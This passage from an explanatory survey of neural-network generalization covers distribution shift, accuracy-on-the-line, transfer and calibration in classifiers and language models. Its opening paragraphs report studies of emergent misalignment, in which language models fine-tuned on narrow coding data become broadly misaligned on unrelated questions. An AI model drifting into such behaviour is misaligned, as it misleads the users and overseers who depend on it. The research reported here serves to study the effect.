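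This effect is broader than that of label noise in CIFAR-10, where the errors stayed within the mislabelled class and the new dog images came from the same distribution as the training images. Questions about other subjects fall outside the distribution of coding requests used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning loss doesn't directly constrain the answers to those questions, so we need to explain why training changes them too.

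Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work that found it across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning added very few new weights. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it was consistent in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Both findings can be true if the effect occurs in many models but is reliable in only a few. In most cases, the models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance.

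*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few examples of good behaviour seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, mostly because the answers in the training data differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the content, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Some reported effects may therefore depend more on surface features of the data than on whether the examples are harmful.

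In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning dataset to see whether a model could fit the data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong case of a run that stayed better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, which can leave the training loss higher. They also found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This held for activations from both the pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, so which questions get misaligned answers depends partly on what the model had learned before it saw the narrow data.

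## Surveys of many trained models under shift and transfer

Some researchers have collected hundreds of existing networks and compared their accuracy on the original task with their accuracy on other data or tasks. These surveys show what is typical of the networks people build, but they separate causes less well than controlled experiments, which change one thing at a time in a few networks.

### A second test set for ImageNet

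For about ten years, researchers tuned image classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, so the classifiers might have fit the quirks of those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this by collecting new test sets in the same way as the old ones. The new CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original came from. The new ImageNet test set has 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals, with labels checked by crowd workers using the original instructions.

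Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet drop amounts to about five years of progress. But the classifiers' ranking hardly changed, as these examples from the ImageNet survey show. The last row is an older method that doesn't use a neural network.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
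|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Chance can't explain the drop, because sampling error with 10,000 images is only about one point. Overfitting to the old test set is also an unlikely cause. It should have affected recent classifiers most, since their designers had the most past results to learn from, and gains on the old images should then have led to smaller gains on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. This doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy on new images by the same amount.

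Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images are slightly harder for the networks. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set, all with correctly labelled images from the same source. The versions differed in the average share of crowd workers who had picked each image as an example of its class. When the share was 73%, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. The share can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though, because workers picked the original images slightly less often (71%) than those in the hardest new version. People also did about equally well on the old and new sets, so the new images don't seem harder for them.

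### Accuracy on the line

Plotting each classifier's new accuracy against its original accuracy produces nearly a straight line. The fit improves on a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The relation is then

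$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{orig}}) + v$$

with the same slope $u$ and intercept $v$ for all the classifiers.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines across more than 3,000 trained models. The table shows some of their results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Original data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
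|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

Nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and other older methods lie on the same line as deep networks. Training a network for longer, changing its size or using as little as 1% of the training images moves it along the line. The line usually lies below the diagonal, so the models lose accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount.

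### Effective robustness

If higher ordinary accuracy usually comes with higher shifted accuracy, a new training method can seem to improve robustness just by producing a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as the height above the line. Let $\beta(a)$ be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard classifier with original accuracy $a$. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is

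$$\rho(f) = a_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta(a_{\text{orig}}(f))$$

CLIP provides an example. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, reports results for CLIP used zero-shot (without any ImageNet training) and for a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features with ImageNet labels. Recht and colleagues' fit on the ordinary scale, $\beta(a) = 1.11a - 20.2$ in percent, gives these approximate values for ImageNet-V2:

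| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 64.4% | 5.7 points |
| With a classifier trained on ImageNet | 85.4% | 75.9% | 74.6% | 1.3 points |

The second version is more accurate on both test sets but has lost most of its effective robustness. It is still the better choice for someone who cares only about accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention produces, which is 5.8 points here. Training the classifier on ImageNet lowered accuracy on some other shifted sets, by 4.7 points on renditions and 2.8 on sketches.

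Taori and colleagues measured 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used techniques meant to improve robustness. Few of these techniques raised effective robustness on new collections of photographs. Several models trained on much more data did better, but only slightly. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the gain, since a network trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNet-V2, while one trained on 300 million images from Google had −0.2.

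Resistance to artificial damage, such as noise and blur, was a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs. Across models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on damaged images, and −0.05 with resistance to adversarial attacks. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP models have high effective robustness on natural shifts but no advantage over standard models on the artificially damaged images of ImageNet-C.

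Some kinds of shift gave different results. One test scores a network on its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points above the line on this test, but they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower than an ordinary ResNet-50. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network did better on both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

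Large-scale pretraining has since produced much larger gains on natural shifts than Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-V2. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that openly available CLIP models keep part of their effective robustness after fine-tuning on ImageNet. But the original CLIP did poorly on data unlike its training images. Without further training, it classified 88.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, while a logistic regression on the raw pixels classified 92.5% correctly. CLIP's developers found almost no similar images in its training data.

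### Explanations of the line

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) starts from the fact that classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. If two classifiers with accuracies of 70% and 80% made mistakes independently, the weaker would be right and the stronger wrong on $0.7 \times 0.2 = 14\%$ of images. Among the 66 ImageNet models in Recht and colleagues' survey, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs.

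Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that the weaker ones do. The middle classifier then beats the weakest on one set of images, which makes up 10% of the data, and the strongest beats the middle one on another 10%. If the shift changes the frequency of each set by at most a fifth, each will make up between 8% and 12% of the new data. The middle classifier's new accuracy is then at most 2 points from the midpoint of the other two, so the three classifiers stay close to a line when new accuracy is plotted against old.

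Neither assumption alone is enough to keep the classifiers close to a line. If the shift may change the frequencies by any amount, the new accuracies could be 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle classifier 20 points above the line through the other two. If the shift is only as large as the one measured between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the three classifiers make mistakes independently, the middle one can still be 16 points off the line. With the same small shift and perfectly nested correct answers, it can be at most 5.5 points off. Mania and Sra's result does not explain why classifiers make such similar mistakes.

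An explanation from Recht and colleagues supplies a possible reason. Suppose each classifier has a skill $s$, each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the classifier gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$. This is the probability that $\tau + Z \le s$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\tau + Z$ is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2 + 1$, so the classifier's accuracy is

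$$a = \Phi\left(\frac{s - m}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

Writing this formula for two test sets and eliminating $s$ gives a straight line on the probit scale, with

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + 1}{\sigma_2^2 + 1}}, \qquad v = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2 + 1}}$$

For example, suppose both test sets have $\sigma = 1$ and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. A classifier with 76% accuracy on the old images then gets about 64% on the new ones, and one with 90% gets about 82%. The better classifier loses fewer percentage points, as in the ImageNet survey.

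Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true cause. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) offered another illustration, in which the data include an easy sub-population. In a simplified version, each classifier gets all the easy images right and some fraction of the hard ones wrong, and its fraction stays the same across test sets. If the share of hard images rises from 20% to 34%, every classifier's error rate grows by a factor of 1.7.

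Barak is more confident. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* he calls the idea that networks vary in skill and inputs vary in difficulty the cleanest explanation of the line. He cites joint work with Kaplun and others in which individual inputs were similarly difficult for different kinds of model. This fits his comparison of networks with students who find the same exercises hard. But one skill number per network can't explain the BERT runs that scored almost equally on ordinary sentence pairs and very differently on swapped ones.

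Miller and colleagues derived the line from a different model, in which images have no assigned difficulty. An input in $d$ dimensions equals $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $\mu$ is a fixed vector. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta \cdot x$. Its accuracy is

$$a_{\text{orig}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right)$$

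The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, adds a vector $\beta\Delta$ in a random direction (with $\Delta$ of length 1), and multiplies the noise by $\gamma$. Substituting these changes into the formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{orig}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The last term differs between classifiers, but a random direction in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the term is usually of order $1/\sqrt{d}$. Dropping it leaves a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 88%, and one with 80% falls to about 72%.

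This explanation also helps predict when the line should fail. If the original data vary more in some directions than in others, adding noise of equal size in all directions breaks the relation, while adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the data preserves it. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found an $R^2$ of 0.44 with equal noise in all directions and 0.93 with noise that matched the data. None of the other explanations led to a comparable successful test. But the proof covers only linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes. Its line also always maps 50% accuracy to 50%, so it can't reproduce the large drops at middling accuracies on ImageNet-V2.

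### Agreement on the line

Fitting the accuracy line for a new kind of data requires labels for that data, and anyone with those labels can measure accuracy directly. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) showed how to estimate the line without them. They measured how often each pair of networks agreed on the original data and how often the pair agreed on the shifted data. On a probit scale, these agreement rates also lay on a line, which nearly coincided with the line for accuracy.

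| Shift | Accuracy: slope, intercept | Agreement: slope, intercept | $R^2$, accuracy | $R^2$, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

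This suggests a way to estimate accuracy on shifted data without labels for that data. A set of networks is run on the shifted data, a line is fitted to their agreement, and its slope and intercept are applied to each network's accuracy on the original data. For a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line predicts $\Phi(0.972 \times 0.842 - 0.274)$, or about 71%, on ImageNet-V2, while the accuracy line gives 69%. Where the relation holds, Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 points for their method. The two lines differ most on CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line would give about 88% instead of 84% for a network with 95% accuracy on the original data.

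Baek and colleagues compared different architectures, and even different stages of one training run, without requiring calibration. Their result therefore doesn't follow from the generalization-disagreement equality, which concerns networks of one architecture in a calibrated ensemble. Agreement needn't equal accuracy on either dataset, as long as the two change in the same way from one dataset to the other. Baek and colleagues have no explanation for this pattern, which seems peculiar to neural networks. For linear models, random forests and other older methods, accuracy often lies on a line, but the line for agreement has a different slope or intercept.

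When accuracy isn't on a line, agreement usually isn't either, as with the tissue images. A scattered plot of agreement is therefore a reason not to trust the estimate. But this check fails if the networks all make the same new mistake. Suppose every network in a set relies on the background to tell cows from camels. When the backgrounds are swapped, the networks still agree with each other as often as before, so the agreement line predicts no loss of accuracy, although nearly all their answers are now wrong.

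### Shifts without a line

The tissue images come from Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer in samples from several hospitals, which stain and photograph their samples differently. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on a new hospital. Neither averaging each type of network over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the variation. Strong augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced it considerably.

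On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one line ($R^2 = 0.88$), while those trained from random weights followed a different line much less closely ($R^2 = 0.54$). Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help networks classify photographs from cameras in new places. On satellite images, which are all taken from above, pretraining instead moved networks along the existing line.

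Baek and colleagues mention other studies in which the relation is curved or even negative, where a negative relation means that classifiers with higher original accuracy do worse after the shift. The Gaussian model shows how this can happen when the shift isn't in a random direction. Suppose a classifier receives two measurements, one of the animal and one of the background. Each equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus independent noise with variance 1. The classifier adds the animal measurement to $w$ times the background measurement. After the shift, the background points to the wrong label.

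| Weight on background, $w$ | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 50% |

Here, higher accuracy on the original data means lower accuracy on the new data. The relation reverses among classifiers that all have $w = 0.5$ and differ only in how much irrelevant noise they add to the sum. One with 84% accuracy on the original data gets 63% on the new data, and one with 91% gets 67%. On the probit scale, these classifiers lie exactly on a rising line. The same shift can therefore produce a positive or a negative relation, depending on which classifiers a survey includes.

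### ImageNet accuracy and transfer

In a 2019 survey of transfer, Kornblith and colleagues reported that better ImageNet classifiers usually make better starting points for other tasks. Miller and colleagues describe the result as a linear relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy after fine-tuning on a range of image classification tasks. Kornblith and colleagues trained the networks on labelled examples of each new task, whereas studies of accuracy on the line usually test networks without such training. Miller and colleagues suggest that both results may belong to a broader pattern of predictable generalization.

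The relation doesn't hold throughout a single training run. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* tracked networks during pretraining and found that transfer improved and then declined significantly, while accuracy on the pretraining dataset kept rising. Task similarity also mattered. The researchers pretrained small networks on one of three datasets of equal size, then fine-tuned them on 600 photographs of house numbers. Pretraining on handwritten digits helped substantially, the same digits upside down helped slightly less, and pictures of clothing barely helped.

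Engineers often have to choose between two sets of ImageNet weights that PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers for many architectures. The newer set has higher ImageNet accuracy. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues froze both versions of 20 architectures and trained linear probes on nine other image datasets. The version with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better in only 37% of the comparisons, so an engineer would have done better by always choosing the older weights than by always choosing the newer ones.

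Two measures of the geometry of the features for ImageNet classes predicted the better version 73% of the time. One is effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the features of a class vary. In an earlier experiment with five architectures trained on CIFAR-10, networks with a higher effective dimension on the CIFAR-10 classes had features that worked better for the CIFAR-100 classes. The correlation within each architecture was between 0.68 and 0.95. This fits the finding that losses that pull each class into a tighter cluster make frozen features less useful for other tasks.

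The results for PyTorch weights are compatible with Kornblith and colleagues' 2019 survey. The survey compared architectures with large differences in ImageNet accuracy, while the two sets of PyTorch weights for one architecture usually differ by only a few points and come from different training recipes. The survey's result also concerned fine-tuning, and in the experiments with different losses, fine-tuning nearly removed the disadvantage of tightly clustered features.

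### Shared data and shared choices

A correlation across models between accuracy on standard and shifted test data doesn't show that raising one will raise the other. In a direct test with CLIP, training a classifier on its features with ImageNet labels raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, about as much as the field had gained in three years, but average accuracy over seven shifted datasets fell slightly.

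The models in these surveys are also far from independent. Researchers copy successful designs from each other and mostly publish networks that do well on ImageNet. A thousand classifiers trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs may have learned the same patterns and so fail on the same new images. The older methods that Miller and colleagues tested make shared architecture an unlikely cause of the line, but those methods were trained on the same photographs. Shared training data remains a plausible cause, and it would explain why many of the clearest departures from the line involve models pretrained on other data.

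The range of models also matters. ImageNet models with accuracies from 21% to 83% can lie close to a line even if the line is little help in telling which of two similar models is better. The best model on the original ImageNet test set came third on the new one. The ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seed are an extreme case, since their ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to their accuracy on damaged images.

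How researchers choose the images in a test set can also affect the shape of the relation. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so the relation bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. In Taori and colleagues' survey, models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each further percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

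## Measurements of calibration in classifiers and language models

The accepted answer to whether neural networks are calibrated has changed twice. Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, which found that small networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that larger image classifiers were overconfident. In 2021, a team at Google found that the newest image models of the time were well calibrated.

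### Overconfident classifiers and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.85% and the ResNet's was 16.53%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Most of the other image and text classifiers in the study had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

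Guo and colleagues then varied the network and its training. Adding layers, or more filters per layer, could lower a ResNet's error but raised its ECE. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. They present these results as correlations and don't claim to have found the cause.

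"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" proposes a mechanism for miscalibration, based on the training curves of a ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the network's cross-entropy on test images rose while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. By then, it classified almost every training image correctly and was lowering its training loss by raising its confidence. Berta and colleagues later measured this conflict between calibration error and refinement error.

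Temperature scaling, which rescales all the logits by one number, corrects much of this overconfidence after training. With a temperature $T$ fitted to held-out examples, the confidence becomes

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94 at $T = 1$ and 0.74 at $T = 2$. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change.

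The table compares ECE on test data after temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number, and after matrix scaling, which applies a full linear map to them.

| Data | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 4.85% | 2.02% | 13.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
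| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | did not converge |
| News articles | Three-layer text network | 8.02% | 4.11% | 9.10% |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling fits 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images and overfits. Guo and colleagues also tried a separate multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. Most of the miscalibration was therefore uniform overconfidence across classes. After temperature scaling removed it, the large ResNet was better calibrated than LeNet.

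### Newer image models

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families. The Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, which don't rely on convolutions, the small sliding filters of earlier image networks, were among the best calibrated. BiT, a family of ResNets with large-scale pretraining, was also accurate and well calibrated, and CLIP was well calibrated given its accuracy.

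Within most families, the larger models had a slightly higher ECE and a lower error rate, which agrees with the 2017 finding. After temperature scaling, the ViT family was better calibrated than the BiT family at any given accuracy, and no change in BiT model size removed the difference.

Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT models on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images and fine-tuned them all on ImageNet. More pretraining data made the models more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, one model had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 as the pretraining set grew, and a larger model had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. The researchers speculate that architecture affects calibration.

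Values this small are hard to measure. The study sorted about 40,000 test images into 100 bins, or 400 per bin. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance alone makes its measured accuracy differ from its confidence by an average of about 0.02 in a bin where it is right half the time, and about 0.009 where it is right 95% of the time. ECE counts these differences as miscalibration, which raises it more for less accurate models and when there are more bins. Among BiT models, the choice of bins determined whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated. The comparison between families is more reliable, because it also held for the Brier score and the cross-entropy.

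Small differences in calibration may also matter little in practice. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty, such as by passing a medical image to a doctor. They compared two BiT models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model incurred a lower total penalty as long as the system declined no more than 70% of cases.

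### The calibration generalization gap

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tried to reconcile these findings by measuring calibration on the training set as well as on new data. The two measurements satisfy

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

The last term is the calibration gap. The inequality holds for any two numbers, but it separates calibration on the training data from how well that calibration carries over to new data. Carrell and colleagues claim, on empirical grounds, that networks trained on cross-entropy usually have an ECE close to zero on the training set and a calibration gap no larger than the generalization gap in error. If both claims hold for a network whose training and test error are similar, it must be well calibrated on test data.

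The experiments used CIFAR-5m, which contains millions of synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. In the main experiments, networks classified images as cars or trucks. One ViT trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs. Early on, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, even though its test error was above 20%. As it began to memorize the training images, its training ECE fell towards zero, while its test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. A ViT that received fresh images throughout had a test ECE of at most about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors.

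An example explains the end of the first run. Suppose a network has memorized its training set and gives every answer with a confidence of nearly 1. If it gets 10% of new images wrong, its ECE is about 0 on the training set and about 0.10 on the test set. The calibration gap is therefore about 0.10, which equals the generalization gap and is the most the second claim allows. During training, the calibration gap stayed below the generalization gap for all the architectures tested, including ResNet, DenseNet, AlexNet, ViT and MLP-Mixer.

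A network that has memorized its training set is trivially well calibrated on it. Good calibration is less obvious early in training, when the network still gets many training images wrong. Finding it at that stage fits the argument of Błasiok and colleagues that training should make any simple correction to the network's predictions.

Guo's measurements fit the account. One of the CIFAR-100 ResNets had a test error of about 27% and almost no training error, so its generalization gap was about 27 points. Its ECE was 12.67%, well within the bound. LeNet presumably memorized less of its training set because the network was so small.

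The account explains less of Minderer's results. An upper bound on calibration error can't predict which of two networks with the same generalization gap is better calibrated, so it is compatible with the differences between ViT and BiT but doesn't explain them. Carrell and colleagues also trained on small synthetic images without pretraining or data augmentation, whereas most models in the 2021 survey were pretrained at large scale and then fine-tuned. Carrell and colleagues leave open exactly which networks and tasks their claims cover.

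### Calibration under distribution shift

A small generalization gap does not ensure good calibration when the data change, because both of its terms refer to the original distribution. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over the 80 damaged versions of each test set. Dropout here means switching off random units at test time and averaging many predictions. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

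| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling improves calibration on corrupted images, but it helps less as the corruption gets more severe. Its single parameter is fitted on uncorrupted images, and that correction is too small when accuracy collapses. In a test on advertising data with randomly altered categories, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble didn't help either, with a median of 0.100.

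An ensemble can lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs because its members may disagree about them. Suppose five networks each put 95% on their answer to a blurred picture and the remaining 5% on the alternative. If three answer "cat" and two answer "dog", the average probability of "cat" is 59%. Averaging can't help when all the members make the same mistake. The benefit doesn't seem to come from the ensemble's extra parameters, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong damage. Most of the benefit came from the first five members.

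Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data usually doesn't lead to better calibration under distribution shift. Two years later, Minderer and colleagues found the opposite. The model families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet largely kept that position on new photographs, renditions and the difficult images of ImageNet-A. Ovadia's study compared ways of estimating uncertainty with the same or similar networks, while Minderer's compared families of models with different architectures and pretraining.

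Newer models still lost calibration as images got worse, but ViT and MLP-Mixer lost it more slowly than the older families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated on clean images, but in most families they were better calibrated on badly damaged ones, especially after temperature scaling. On the shifted test sets, more accurate models tended to be better calibrated, so choosing a model for its accuracy may also improve calibration there.

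### Grouping language models' answers by meaning

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is also the model's confidence in answer B. Base models are typically well calibrated in this sense, but "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) and "GPT-4 Technical Report" (OpenAI, 2023) both report that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of post-training, can damage this calibration.

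Calibration is harder to measure on open-ended questions, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might reply "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The model's confidence that the capital is Canberra is spread across these replies, so the probability of any one of them doesn't measure it.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple estimated a language model's confidence in its answers by sampling 50 replies to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If 35 replies mean Canberra, 13 Sydney and 2 Melbourne, the model's answer is Canberra, with 70% confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if these confidences match how often its answers are right. For short and worked answers to mathematics problems, a program extracted and compared the final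 results. For most other replies, a second language model extracted the answers, and on trivia and factual questions it also decided which ones meant the same thing.

The pretraining objective doesn't refer to groups of answers, so semantic calibration would be a by-product. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step mechanism for it. The first step extends the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues to groups of answers. If a model's top answer is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, shifting probability from every wording of that answer to all the other replies could lower the model's loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction of this type lowers its expected loss.

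The next step is to assume that pretraining makes every easily learned correction. A related theorem supports this assumption for simpler models, but nobody has proved it for language models.

In the third step, the researchers ask when such a correction is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. Let $p$ be the model's original probability for the next token $z_i$, given the question $x$ and the text so far. Let $g$ be the probability that the finished reply will fall in the top group if the model writes $z_i$ next. The corrected probability is then

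$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g(z_{\le i})\bigr]$$

where $\tau$ sets the size of the correction and depends on the model's confidence. Lowering a confidence of 70% to 60% takes $\tau \approx -0.44$. Suppose the model has written "The capital of Australia is". The token "Canberra" has $g = 1$, so its probability gets multiplied by 0.64, and "Sydney" has $g = 0$ and a multiplier of 1. If the original probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, they become 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling to add up to one.

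To apply the formula, the network must be able to compute $g$ at every token. It must also compute its overall confidence before it writes the first token, because $\tau$ depends on that confidence. This requires information about which answers the network is likely to give, but not about which answer is correct. The researchers proved that a small circuit can make the correction from these quantities, so the network could represent it. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent would learn it.

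### Tests of semantic calibration

The mechanism leads to three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training with reinforcement learning may break this calibration, because it doesn't minimize cross-entropy. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, may break it too, because on a hard problem the model can't predict its final answer before it has worked through those steps.

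Nakkiran and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, in more than 650 experiments. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). They used prompts with five worked examples to get the models to reply with a short answer or a full sentence. For mathematics, they also tested chain-of-thought reasoning.

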